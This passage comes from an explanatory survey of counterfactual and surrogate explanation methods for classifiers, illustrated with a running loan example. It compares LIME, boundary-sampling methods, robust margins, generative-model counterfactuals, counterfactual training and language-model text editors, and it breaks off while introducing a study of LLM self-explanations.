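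The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) describes its steps. LIME draws random inputs with the same average and spread as the data and gets the classifier's probability for each. It then fits a linear regression to these probabilities, giving more weight to inputs closer to the one being explained. By default the weight is e^(−distance²/width²), where the width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With two features measured in standard deviations, a random input one standard deviation away still has a weight of 0.41.

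This is not very local, as the loan tree shows. If applications are spread evenly over the possible range, LIME's coefficients for our applicant are about 0.44 for income and −0.30 for debt, per standard deviation (ignoring a mild penalty on large coefficients). Income looks more important, although the nearest approved application differs only in debt. If our applicant moved in the direction of these coefficients, they would be approved after cutting debt by $5,000 and raising income by $14,700, but the raise would contribute nothing to the approval. The income coefficient is large because LIME's samples reach well past the $60,000 threshold, which matters for many applications but isn't the part of the boundary closest to this one.

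Laugel and colleagues found the same fault when they used LIME to explain a random forest trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. They ran LIME on three points near which the forest's boundary runs in different directions, but got three lines with similar slopes that followed the overall trend of the data. For one point, the line sloped upwards although the nearest stretch of boundary slopes downwards.

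To fix this, they sample around the boundary instead of around the input. They use the first stage of Growing Spheres to find the nearest point with a different decision, draw training points evenly from a ball centred there, and fit the surrogate to those points. To compare methods, they scored every surrogate on the same small ball around the original input, using the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On credit card defaults, LIME scored 0.67. A narrower weighting, tuned for each dataset, raised this only to 0.70, while sampling at the boundary raised it to 0.85. Across four real datasets, boundary sampling improved on standard LIME by between 0.10 and 0.18.

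Both stages fill a ball with random points, which doesn't work when there are many features. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) replace both stages in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. Their method finds the nearest training examples with the opposite decision and searches for the boundary along the straight line from the input to each one. Suppose the lender has an approved application on file with income 5 and debt 0.5. The classifier approves the midpoint between it and our applicant (income 4.5, debt 1.25), so the boundary lies in the half nearer the applicant. The classifier refuses the midpoint of that half (income 4.25, debt 1.625), so the boundary lies between the two midpoints. Ten halvings locate the crossing, at income 4.33 and debt 1.5, to within a thousandth of the line's length, however many features there are.

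The method repeats this for each selected example and keeps the crossing closest to the applicant. It then generates points on both sides of the boundary near that crossing, usually changing only a few features at a time, and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's decisions on those points. Near the crossing in the loan tree, only debt affects the decision, so the coefficient for income would be close to zero.

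Vlassopoulos and colleagues tested the method on artificial flowers, which they divided into two classes using two flat boundaries in five measurements. Because they knew the boundaries, they could compare each explanation's coefficients with the direction of the nearest one. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, their method averaged 0.91 and LIME 0.67. LIME received only yes-or-no decisions in this test, but the gap was similar when a neural network classified pictures of the flowers and supplied probabilities.

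They also measured how far an input must move in the direction of an explanation before the decision changes. On heart-rhythm data with 279 features, the average was 1.03 for their method and 2.92 for LIME, whose direction never reached the boundary for 10% of patients. This comparison favours their method because the method tunes one of its settings to minimise this distance. A surrogate can fit well around an input and still fail to show how to change the decision. On breast cancer data, another surrogate method, MAPLE, matched the classifier's probabilities well (an R² of 84%), but its direction missed the boundary in 29% of cases.

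The two kinds of surrogate can contradict each other. For one patient in a heart disease dataset, the number of major blood vessels visible in a scan counted strongly towards heart disease in the boundary-based explanation and strongly against it in LIME's. Vlassopoulos and colleagues don't treat this as simply an error in LIME, since LIME describes how the classifier's probability varies around the patient, while their method describes the boundary nearest the patient. They argue that people usually care about the boundary, as when someone refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision rather than what would have lowered an estimated risk from 0.62 to 0.61. That seems right for a refused applicant, but a doctor who wants to know whether the risk is rising might prefer LIME's explanation, provided the probabilities are trustworthy.

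*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) brackets the boundary more tightly. It creates 150 neighbours by adding a little random noise to the input. On each neighbour it runs an adversarial attack, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision. It then attacks the result to flip the decision back. For the loan tree, a neighbour with a debt of $19,000 might lead to an approved point at $14,900 and then a refused one at $15,100. The 150 pairs give 300 training points, all close to the boundary and half of them on each side. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to these points.

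Khadka and colleagues tried ABLE with four attacks on 18 neural networks (three designs on each of six datasets). They measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's. To measure stability, they added slight noise to the input and compared the five most important features before and after. The stability score is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so if one of the five changes, the score is 0.67. The table gives averages over the 18 networks, except for the times, which are for the simplest design. GLIME is a variant of LIME that builds the weights into the sampling.

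| Method | Fidelity | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, multi-step attack | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.37 |
| ABLE, single-step attack | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12 |
| ABLE, attack by queries only | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.12 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15 |

ABLE greatly improves fidelity but only slightly improves stability. The version that needs only queries, the one an outside auditor could use, is no more stable than GLIME. Some version of ABLE had the highest fidelity on 16 of the 18 networks. Both exceptions involved TabNet, a design for tabular data. With TabNet on census incomes, LIME's fidelity was 0.946, compared with 0.874 for the best version of ABLE. Khadka and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to find small changes that flip TabNet's decisions.

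The fidelity figures are also hard to compare because each method is scored on its own neighbourhood. ABLE has to match the network only within a small radius of the input, while LIME has to match it across a much wider sample, and a linear model fits a small region more easily. Widening ABLE's radius from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered its fidelity only from 0.908 to 0.890, so neighbourhood size alone may not explain the gap between the two methods. Still, Laugel and colleagues' test on a shared neighbourhood is better evidence that sampling at the boundary helps, and the gains there were smaller.

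Another option is to use a nonlinear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does this and reports prediction errors 32% lower on average than those of LIME and similar methods. However, the explanation can no longer be expressed as one coefficient per feature.

Even a perfect straight surrogate is accurate only locally. The rule "debt of at most $15,000" describes the loan tree's boundary correctly for incomes between $30,000 and $60,000, but someone with an income of $70,000 and a debt of $20,000 would wrongly conclude from it that the lender would refuse them. Testing a suggested change on the original classifier can reveal such errors, but a list of coefficients doesn't specify a change to test.

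### Aiming past the boundary

A minimal counterfactual lies on the boundary or just past it, so almost any shortfall reverses the decision. Under the original loan formula, an applicant who cuts the debt to exactly $10,000 scores 0 and gets the loan, but would be refused with one dollar less income. A margin guards against this by requiring a higher score, which means the applicant must make a larger change.

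For a linear classifier, the extra distance needed for robustness is easy to calculate. *FASTER-CE* (2022) gives the condition: a counterfactual remains valid under any shift of length up to ε if its score exceeds the threshold by ε times the length of the weight vector. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2, that length is 1.44. Protection against any combined shift of $2,000 (ε = 0.2) therefore requires a score of 0.29, and the shortest path to approval grows by the length of the shift, from 0.83 to 1.03 units. The increase is slightly larger for an applicant who changes only debt, who must pay off $12,400 instead of $10,000.

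*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) turns the margin into a range for each feature, and every combination of values within those ranges is still valid. If income and debt may each miss their targets by $2,000, the score has to be at least 0.4, because both could miss in the bad direction at once. The explanation becomes "a debt within $2,000 of $6,700 and an income within $2,000 of $40,000". This is easier to act on than a single point, since few people hit a financial target to the dollar. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same trade-off between robustness and distance with a method that guarantees the user a minimum level of robustness and manages the distance within that constraint.

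A margin can also take the form of a probability. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) has the user or the decision-maker fix the required confidence before the search, so that they can compare the cost of several levels. If we convert the loan score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, a score of 0 becomes 50%, and our applicant faces these choices:

| Required probability | Extra income, if debt stays the same | Debt paid off, if income stays the same |
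|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 60% | $20,100 | $13,400 |
| 75% | $28,700 | $19,200 |
| 90% | $42,500 | impossible |

The last row shows that a margin can rule out an option. The applicant owes $20,000, and paying off all of it would bring the probability to only 77%.

The lender approves every application above 50%, so an applicant who meets a 90% requirement is certain to get the loan, not just 90% likely. The 90% isn't necessarily the chance of repayment either. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that training usually aims at correct decisions and often leaves the probabilities uncalibrated, meaning they don't match how often the predicted outcome occurs.

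With trees, a counterfactual with a high probability may still be very close to the boundary. The loan tree approves an application with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $15,000 with probability 1, but refuses it if the debt is one dollar higher. The margin therefore has to apply to the features rather than the probability. Feature tweaking moves each changed feature past its threshold by a fixed amount, for which Lucic and Haned tried values from 0.1% to 10% of the feature's range. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada note that tighter limits on each feature can keep a counterfactual inside its box rather than on the edge.

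The right size for the margin depends on what might go wrong, which can't be determined from the classifier. A margin of 0.4 in the score is enough if the more cautious lender raises the threshold to 0.4, but it might not be enough if a lender retrains the whole model. A margin also makes the explanation less accurate about the present decision. An applicant who hears that a debt of $6,700 would have been enough, but not that $10,000 would have been too, will overestimate how far they were from approval.

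## Realistic counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The attacks that ABLE uses to locate the boundary come from research on how to fool classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier get it wrong. In one well-known case, an image classifier identified a 3-D-printed turtle as a rifle. A minimal counterfactual is also a slightly altered input that gets a different decision, so a search for a counterfactual can easily return an adversarial example. A bank that asks why its classifier refused an applicant might then learn only how to trick the classifier.

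### The same search under two names

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that minimising a loss like Wachter and colleagues' can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. The attack DeepFool, for example, changes an input by

−score / (length of the gradient)² × gradient

and repeats the step until the decision changes. For the loan classifier, the gradient is just the pair of weights, and a single step leads to the nearest approved application by Euclidean distance, with about $4,600 more income and $7,000 less debt.

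Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) show in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that for linear classifiers, Wachter's counterfactual method can return the same point as DeepFool and another popular adversarial attack if their settings match. They also compared which features the methods change most. For a neural network that predicts bail decisions, the rank correlation between Wachter's method and DeepFool was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. Both fields also have methods that aim for realism, and these can agree closely. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that uses a generative model to stay close to real data, had a correlation of 1.00 with an attack that does the same, but only 0.65 with DeepFool.

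Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but add that it often describes an impossible world, and that attackers choose distances that suit their own aims. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in meaning. An applicant understands "debt" but not "pixel 412", so a list of changed pixels explains nothing. They think satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

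Freiesleben disagrees with both. He imagines a digit classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, since someone can alter a 3 until it really is a 9, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies anything. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. Meaningful features also don't prevent attacks. In another of his examples, a bank's online form asks how many pets the applicant has, and someone gets the loan by claiming two more than they own.

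Misclassification is a clear test for adversarial examples when the inputs are digits, but it is hard to apply to loan applications. An applicant who pays off $10,000 of debt and one who hides the same amount submit the same numbers, but only the second deceives the lender. Whether the approval is a mistake therefore depends on facts outside the input. A hypothetical application may have no correct decision to compare with, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label.

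A smaller difference he sees is that closeness to the original input matters more for counterfactuals than for attacks. An attack can change more than necessary and still be an attack, but a counterfactual that does so can mislead. For instance, it might change an applicant's gender along with their debt when gender has no effect on the decision.

Image classifiers' decisions are especially easy to flip because images have so many features. Changing both loan features by 0.01 ($100) moves the score by at most 0.02. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features, and if each has a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, changing every pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 3.9. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this kind of explanation in 2015, and others have blamed gaps in the training data. Freiesleben also describes a 2019 account by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that classifiers learn patterns that predict the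 class but that people don't use. If they are right, an imperceptible change may accurately describe how the classifier works, and a more sensible-looking change would hide the patterns it uses.

### Staying close to real cases

The most direct way to get a realistic counterfactual is to return a real case with the desired decision, but Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that the applicant also needs a realistic route to it. Their method builds a graph whose nodes are real cases and whose edges join similar cases. Each edge's weight is its length times −log(density), where the density, between 0 and 1, measures how common cases are around the edge's midpoint. The user can remove edges that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a case that the classifier approves with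 enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

Suppose the lender has an approved application on file with income 4 and debt 0.8. It is 1.2 units from our applicant, but few people with this income owe so little, and the density halfway there is 0.05. The edge has weight 1.2 × 3.0 = 3.6. Another approved application, with income 6 and debt 2, is 2 units away, which is too far for a direct edge, but a refused application with income 5 and debt 2 lies in between, and the density along the way is 0.5. The two edges have weight 0.69 each, or 1.4 in total. This is less than 3.6, so FACE recommends raising income by $20,000 in two steps.

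Poyiadzi and colleagues add that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse. An applicant who follows advice into such a region may get the loan and then default on it. FACE's own routes also need some caution because they link different people and don't show that any one person moved along them. For example, the person earning $50,000 may have a different profession.

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on artificial data and on handwritten digits, where a route from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing 0s. A common implementation of FACE uses memory that grows with the square of the number of cases, so the experiments in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a sample. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on FACE but uses continuous paths, and penalizes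 each short stretch by its length times the negative log-likelihood of the data there.

A method can also require a minimum density without tying the counterfactual to cases on file. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, do this in their method PPCEF. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into the distribution of the data through a chain of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the network can calculate the density at any input. PPCEF minimises

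distance + λ × [max(0, 0.5 + ε − p) + max(0, δ − density)]

Here p is the classifier's probability for the desired decision, ε is a small margin, and the density is that of real cases with the desired outcome. The threshold δ is the median density in the training data. Once a candidate meets both conditions, the two penalties are zero and only the distance matters.

With a logistic regression classifier and data on law students, 39% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method met the density threshold, compared with all of PPCEF's. On digit images with 64 features, the figures were 8% and 100%, but the sum of the absolute changes was larger for PPCEF (8.27 against 2.47). On the law data, PPCEF's counterfactuals were closer than those from Wachter's method (0.37 against 0.45). This mainly shows that Wachter's method hadn't found the nearest counterfactuals, since an extra requirement can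 never bring the nearest valid point closer.

The perfect pass rates are also less impressive than they look, because PPCEF optimises the same density that the test measures. The threshold is a median, so about half of the real cases would fail the test, and a lender using this definition of plausibility would treat many of its own customers as unrealistic.

### Searching inside a generative model

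Instead of penalising unrealistic inputs, a search can use a model that seldom produces them. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced a method of this kind called REVISE. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an input. REVISE works as follows:

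1. Train the autoencoder on the same data as the classifier.
2. Encode the original input x as a code z.
3. Decode z into a candidate G(z) and calculate the loss, ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ × d(x, G(z)). The first term penalises the classifier f for not giving the desired decision y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input.
4. Move z a little in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the classifier and the autoencoder unchanged.
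5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the classifier gives the desired decision.

Suppose most of the lender's applicants owe $10,000 plus a quarter of their income, and the autoencoder has compressed each application to a single number, the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars. Our applicant fits the pattern exactly and has a code of 4. As the search raises the code to 5 and then 6, the decoder returns debts of $22,500 and $25,000, with scores of −0.7 and −0.2. The score reaches 0 at 6.4, so the counterfactual is an income of $64,000 and a debt of $26,000.

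On real data, the decoder's output can still be inconsistent. Joshi and colleagues give an example from a dataset on credit card defaults, in which REVISE produced a most recent bill of 2,060 but a highest bill over the last six months of 1,549. The method they compared it with, an integer program that ignores the data distribution, produced a similar inconsistency by raising the client's most recent payment from 80 to 6,010 while leaving the highest payment of the last six months at 110.

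*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) adds more terms to an autoencoder's loss to prevent such contradictions. Some come from experts, such as a rule that anyone who gains a higher level of education must also get older. Others come from an algorithm that infers from the data which features influence each other. Further terms penalise outliers and the number of changed features. Penalties discourage violations but don't rule them out, so a lender would still have to check each suggestion.

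According to *Clarity* (2022), REVISE's latent search generally produces less noisy images than a search over individual pixels, though some of its images still look unrealistic.

Diffusion models produce better images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and in doing so it learns which small changes make a noisy picture more like a real one. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how several methods combine this with the gradient of a classifier. One of them, DiME, roughly goes through these steps:

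1. Add noise to the original image, but not so much that its layout disappears.
2. Run the diffusion model from the noisy image all the way to a clean one, because an ordinary classifier can't read noisy images reliably.
3. Calculate a loss on the clean image. It has the same form as before, −log p(y′ | clean image) + λ × distance from the original image.
4. Go back to the noisy image and remove a little noise, while also shifting the image in the direction that lowers the loss.
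5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation. If the noise takes 60 steps to remove, the repeated runs use the diffusion model about 1,800 times. Another method, DVCE, estimates the clean image in a single step instead. Medical researchers have used diffusion counterfactuals to turn a scan with signs of disease into a healthy version of it, so that the difference between the two marks the affected region.

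Bayes' rule shows where each change in the image comes from:

gradient of log p(x | y′) = gradient of log p(x) + gradient of log p(y′ | x)

The first term on the right belongs to the diffusion model and the second to the classifier. If we convert the loan score to a probability with the logistic formula, the classifier's term for our applicant is 0.61 for income and −0.92 for debt. Suppose applications like this one become more common as debt rises, so that the diffusion model's term for debt is +0.5. The two debt terms sum to −0.42, so the diffusion model cancels more than half of the classifier's push towards less debt.

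### Realism from a second model

The REVISE example has the same problem. Its counterfactual has $6,000 more debt than the original application, even though the loan classifier subtracts points for debt. The added debt comes entirely from the autoencoder. With the original debt, an income of $55,000 would have been enough, and the counterfactual's additional $9,000 of income only offsets the added debt. An applicant could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the lender likes people to borrow. The more a counterfactual's realism depends on a separate model of the data, the less readers can learn from it about the classifier.

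*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. A plausible counterfactual fits the real data for the target class, and a faithful one fits the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. To estimate the learned distribution, the method treats inputs with a high raw score for a class as typical of it, and draws samples by starting from random inputs and moving them towards higher scores with some added noise.

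Their method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to Wachter's loss, one for a low raw score and one for an uncertain prediction. It needs no separate data model. They compared it with REVISE and Wachter's method on California housing data, using two groups of neural networks. One group had learned only to classify, while the other, made up of joint energy models, had also learned to generate realistic inputs. The table shows the counterfactuals' average distance from two sets of examples, so lower is better in both columns.

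| Classifier | Method | Distance from real examples | Distance from the classifier's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Joint energy models | Wachter | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Joint energy models | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are about equally realistic for ordinary networks and joint energy models, so someone who saw only these could not tell that the joint energy models had learned a much more realistic distribution. ECCCo's counterfactuals reveal the difference, because they are far from real examples for the ordinary networks and close to them for the joint energy models.

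ECCCo's lead in the last column is partly by construction, since ECCCo raises the same scores that the samples come from. A deeper problem is that this definition of faithfulness depends on more than the classifier's behaviour. Adding the same amount to every class's raw score at some input leaves the classifier's decision and probabilities there unchanged, but changes how typical the input appears. Two classifiers that agree about every possible input can therefore have different "faithful" counterfactuals. The measure may still be a useful warning sign.

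Realism can also hide a flaw that a less realistic counterfactual would expose. Freiesleben shows an image of a 0 with a few scattered dots added around it, which a neural network classified as a 5. The dots have nothing to do with which digit someone wrote, so the image exposes a spurious cue. He imagines a postal service that pays €5 for every misdelivered letter, which would make the dots useful to a fraudster. They would be just as useful to the engineers who have to fix the network. An autoencoder trained only on clean digits would probably have removed the dots, leaving the engineers with a well-formed 5 that did not reveal the fault. It therefore makes sense to search without a data model first when debugging, though realism is more useful to a refused applicant.

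### Training classifiers to have realistic counterfactuals

The joint energy models suggest that changing the classifier instead of the explanation could resolve the conflict. Making the classifier resistant to adversarial changes also seems to help. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, cite earlier findings that counterfactuals are more meaningful for robust classifiers. One earlier study found that realistic counterfactuals are almost trivial to generate for groups of networks that have been trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a method called adversarial training.

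Counterfactual training combines both ideas. In each round, it takes some of the training inputs, picks another class for each at random, and runs a gradient search for a counterfactual in that class. It pairs each successful counterfactual with a real example of the class. It also saves an early stage of each search, at which no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and uses it as an adversarial example with the original label. The network then minimises

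classification error + λ₁ × (score of the counterfactual − score of the real example) + λ₂ × error on the adversarial examples + λ₃ × (sum of the two squared scores)

where both scores are raw scores for the chosen class. In the loan example, the counterfactual with income 4 and debt 1 scores 0, and a real approved applicant with income 7 and debt 1 scores 2.4. The difference is −2.4. Training makes it more negative by raising scores around real approved applicants and lowering them where the search ended, so the next search has to go further towards realistic cases. The last term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

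The method can also protect a feature that nobody can change, such as age. It copies the counterfactual's age into the real example before comparing them, so a difference in age doesn't affect the result. This should make the network rely more on features that people can change. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers under fairly strict assumptions about the data.

They compared networks with and without counterfactual training, using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The table gives their results for the five real datasets. Negative numbers mean that counterfactual training made things worse, and an asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant. The protected feature was age, except for the digits, where it was the top and bottom rows of pixels.

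| Dataset | Reduction in distance from real examples | Reduction in change needed, with protected features | Validity without the training | Validity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.2%* | 4%* | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 10.7% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | −18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 66% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.4% | −35% | 100% | 100% |

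These gains are much smaller than the headline reduction in implausibility of up to 90%. That figure comes from artificial data arranged in concentric circles, and from a different measure, which compares the distribution of the counterfactuals with that of the real examples. By that measure, implausibility fell by 25% to 63% on the four tabular datasets in the table and did not change significantly on the digits.

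The averages also cover only valid counterfactuals. On the census data, almost a third of the searches failed after counterfactual training, and these may well have been the harder cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches can raise the share that succeed, and that the training is meant to remove adversarial counterfactuals that require little change. This defence is reasonable for the digits, where small, meaningless changes were enough to fool the ordinary network, but less convincing for credit card defaults, where more than a quarter of searches failed and the successful ones required larger changes.

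Protecting age had mixed effects too. The network's sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card data, but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that this dataset may violate their assumptions or may not suit their way of measuring sensitivity.

The evidence on robustness is stronger. When Altmeyer and colleagues attacked the networks with changes of up to 0.1 per feature, the accuracy of some ordinary networks fell almost to zero, while networks with counterfactual training lost much less. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The adversarial term without the comparison between counterfactuals and real examples also improved plausibility on most datasets, including the real tabular ones. On the two lending datasets, the full method did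 no better than the partial versions. A lender that already trains its classifier to resist attacks may therefore have much of the benefit of counterfactual training.

Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani used adversarial training for nearly the opposite purpose. As Altmeyer and colleagues describe it, their method makes it easier to change a classifier's decision to the favourable one, so that more of the people it refuses have a way to get approved. Both kinds of training can change which applicants get a loan, whereas the other methods in this section leave every decision unchanged.

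## Counterfactuals for text and from language models

The loan classifier's inputs are numbers, so a search can raise income by a dollar and see how the score responds, but it can't change a word by a small amount. Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient shows how the score would respond if an embedding shifted slightly, but the shifted embedding usually matches no actual word. A search therefore has to replace whole words, and there are far too many possible replacements to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 6.9 million ways to replace one word in a 230-word review and about 24 trillion ways to replace two.

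Researchers also have no agreed measure of distance between texts. The usual choice is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. In a loan applicant's letter to the lender, "I can repay the loan" is one edit away from "I cannot repay the loan", which means the opposite, while "My income is modest" is seven edits away from "I do not earn a great deal", which means much the same. Another measure turns each text into a single embedding and compares the embeddings. This handles paraphrases better, but the distance then depends on the model that produces the embeddings.

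The edited text also has to stay fluent. A garbled sentence may change the decision only because it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than an explanation. Martens and Provost only deleted words from web pages, which leaves far fewer edits to search but often breaks the grammar.

### Filling in the blanks

Early editors got fluent text by having a language model fill gaps. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, started with T5, a language model that can restore missing stretches of text. They blanked out between 20% and 55% of the words in each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients, and put the text's label in front. T5 then learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. To explain a decision, MiCE works as follows:

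1. Put the desired label in front of the text and blank out the words with the largest gradients, up to some share of the text.
2. Sample 15 ways of filling the gaps and run the classifier on each.
3. Blank out less if one of them gets the desired label and more if none does. Four such steps narrow down the share, which never exceeds 55%.
4. If nothing has worked, keep the three most promising texts and start another round, up to a maximum of three.

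In one example, a model chooses "by train" as the answer to a reading-comprehension question. MiCE changes the answer to "on foot" by replacing "the train station" with "your home on foot". It also changes "town" to "house", which looks unnecessary.

MiCE changed the classifier's decision for every movie review in the test. The words it replaced, added or removed amounted to 17% of the review's length. On reading-comprehension questions it succeeded 92% of the time, with edits amounting to 33% of the text. For reviews, edits grew to 26% when MiCE blanked out random words instead of using gradients to choose them, and to 36% when it used T5 without the extra training. Ross and colleagues found that people's own edits of reviews were about as large as MiCE's. In a 230-word review, a 17% edit is about 40 words. Unlike the exact methods for trees, MiCE gives no lower bound on the size of the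 edit needed, so a much smaller one might have been enough.

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients and a newly trained editor for each task. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) instead trained one general-purpose editor by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on existing pairs of original and altered sentences. A user can ask for a type of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and mark where it should go. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that many classification tasks have no such pairs to train on.

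Polyjuice generates sentences without using the classifier. To get an explanation, the user runs the classifier on these sentences and keeps those that change its output most. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) therefore doubts that Polyjuice explains a particular model. This objection seems too strong when applied to validity, since a sentence that changes the classifier's decision does so however it was generated. It has more force when applied to the choice of sentences, because the classifier's oddest behavior will go unnoticed unless Polyjuice happens to generate a sentence that triggers it.

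### A language model proposes and the classifier checks

Modern language models can edit text on request without special training. McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five methods in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* and found that the language models' edits read naturally but often failed to change the classifier's decision. Word-substitution methods that use the classifier's internals changed it more often.

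Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, tried two ways of using the classifier when generating counterfactuals with a language model. The first takes the quarter of the words with the largest classifier gradients and lists them in the prompt. The second asks for five or ten candidates, runs the classifier on all of them and, among those that get the desired decision, returns the one closest to the original text. If none do, it returns the closest candidate overall.

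The table shows their results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as the editor. The two tasks were classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Method | Validity, reviews | Tokens changed | Validity, sentence pairs | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 85% | 5.6 |
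| Plain prompt | 93% | 46.2 | 45% | 5.3 |
| Prompt with important words | 94% | 45.4 | 40% | 4.4 |
| Classifier picks from candidates | 99% | 34.6 | 84% | 3.7 |
| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% | 3.3 |

Letting the classifier pick is about as effective as MiCE, with smaller edits and no training. On sentence pairs, the comparison of edit sizes slightly favors the picking method, because the averages include failed edits and this method deliberately returns short ones when it fails. Its validity there is also lower than it would be if each attempt had an independent 45% chance of success. In that case, all ten attempts would fail on about 0.3% of the pairs (0.55¹⁰), but all ten failed on 16%. Some inputs are evidently much harder than others, and further attempts don't help much with those.

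Listing the important words did not help on sentence pairs. The language models changed most of the listed words, but sometimes only from "standing" to "stands". Nguyen and colleagues add that the words that matter for the present decision aren't always the ones to change to get a different decision. The quality of the list may matter too, since *FitCF* (2025) reports that more faithful importance scores correlate strongly with better counterfactuals.

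A language model has also learned what positive reviews look like, so it could write a valid counterfactual without any information about the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on reviews with the labels swapped, which made it wrong 83% of the time. The editor now had to make a review more negative to get the label "positive". For an accurate classifier, every method had a validity of at least 97%. For the reversed one, validity was 16% to 38% using prompts with important words, depending on the language model. When the classifier picked, validity was 44% with Llama 2 and 76% to 79% with the two newer models.

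People often want an explanation because they suspect an error, even though nobody would deploy a classifier that is wrong 83% of the time. Suppose the lender's text classifier rejects any letter that mentions a dog. A language model asked to get the letter approved would probably write about a higher income, and if that worked, the explanation would be valid but the rule about dogs would go unnoticed. The check removes false counterfactuals but can't supply ones that the language model didn't propose.

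Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) tested three kinds of counterfactual generator on central bank statements and concluded that the generators may not handle specialist vocabulary well enough to produce plausible text. Experts and non-experts both preferred the methods that changed the text least.

### Asking a model to explain its own decision

A language model can also be the classifier. It might classify a patient's risk of heart disease as high based on age and blood pressure. A doctor could then ask it what would have to be different for the answer to be "low", and the model's reply would be a self-generated counterfactual. Getting this reply takes one more question, but the model usually writes it without first classifying the altered case, so the reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour and may be wrong.

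Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how often such predictions are right and how close the counterfactuals are to minimal. The second question is usually unanswerable for text, because nobody can find the true minimum. They got around this by describing small tables of data in words. Each of three tasks had between two and four features with a limited number of values:

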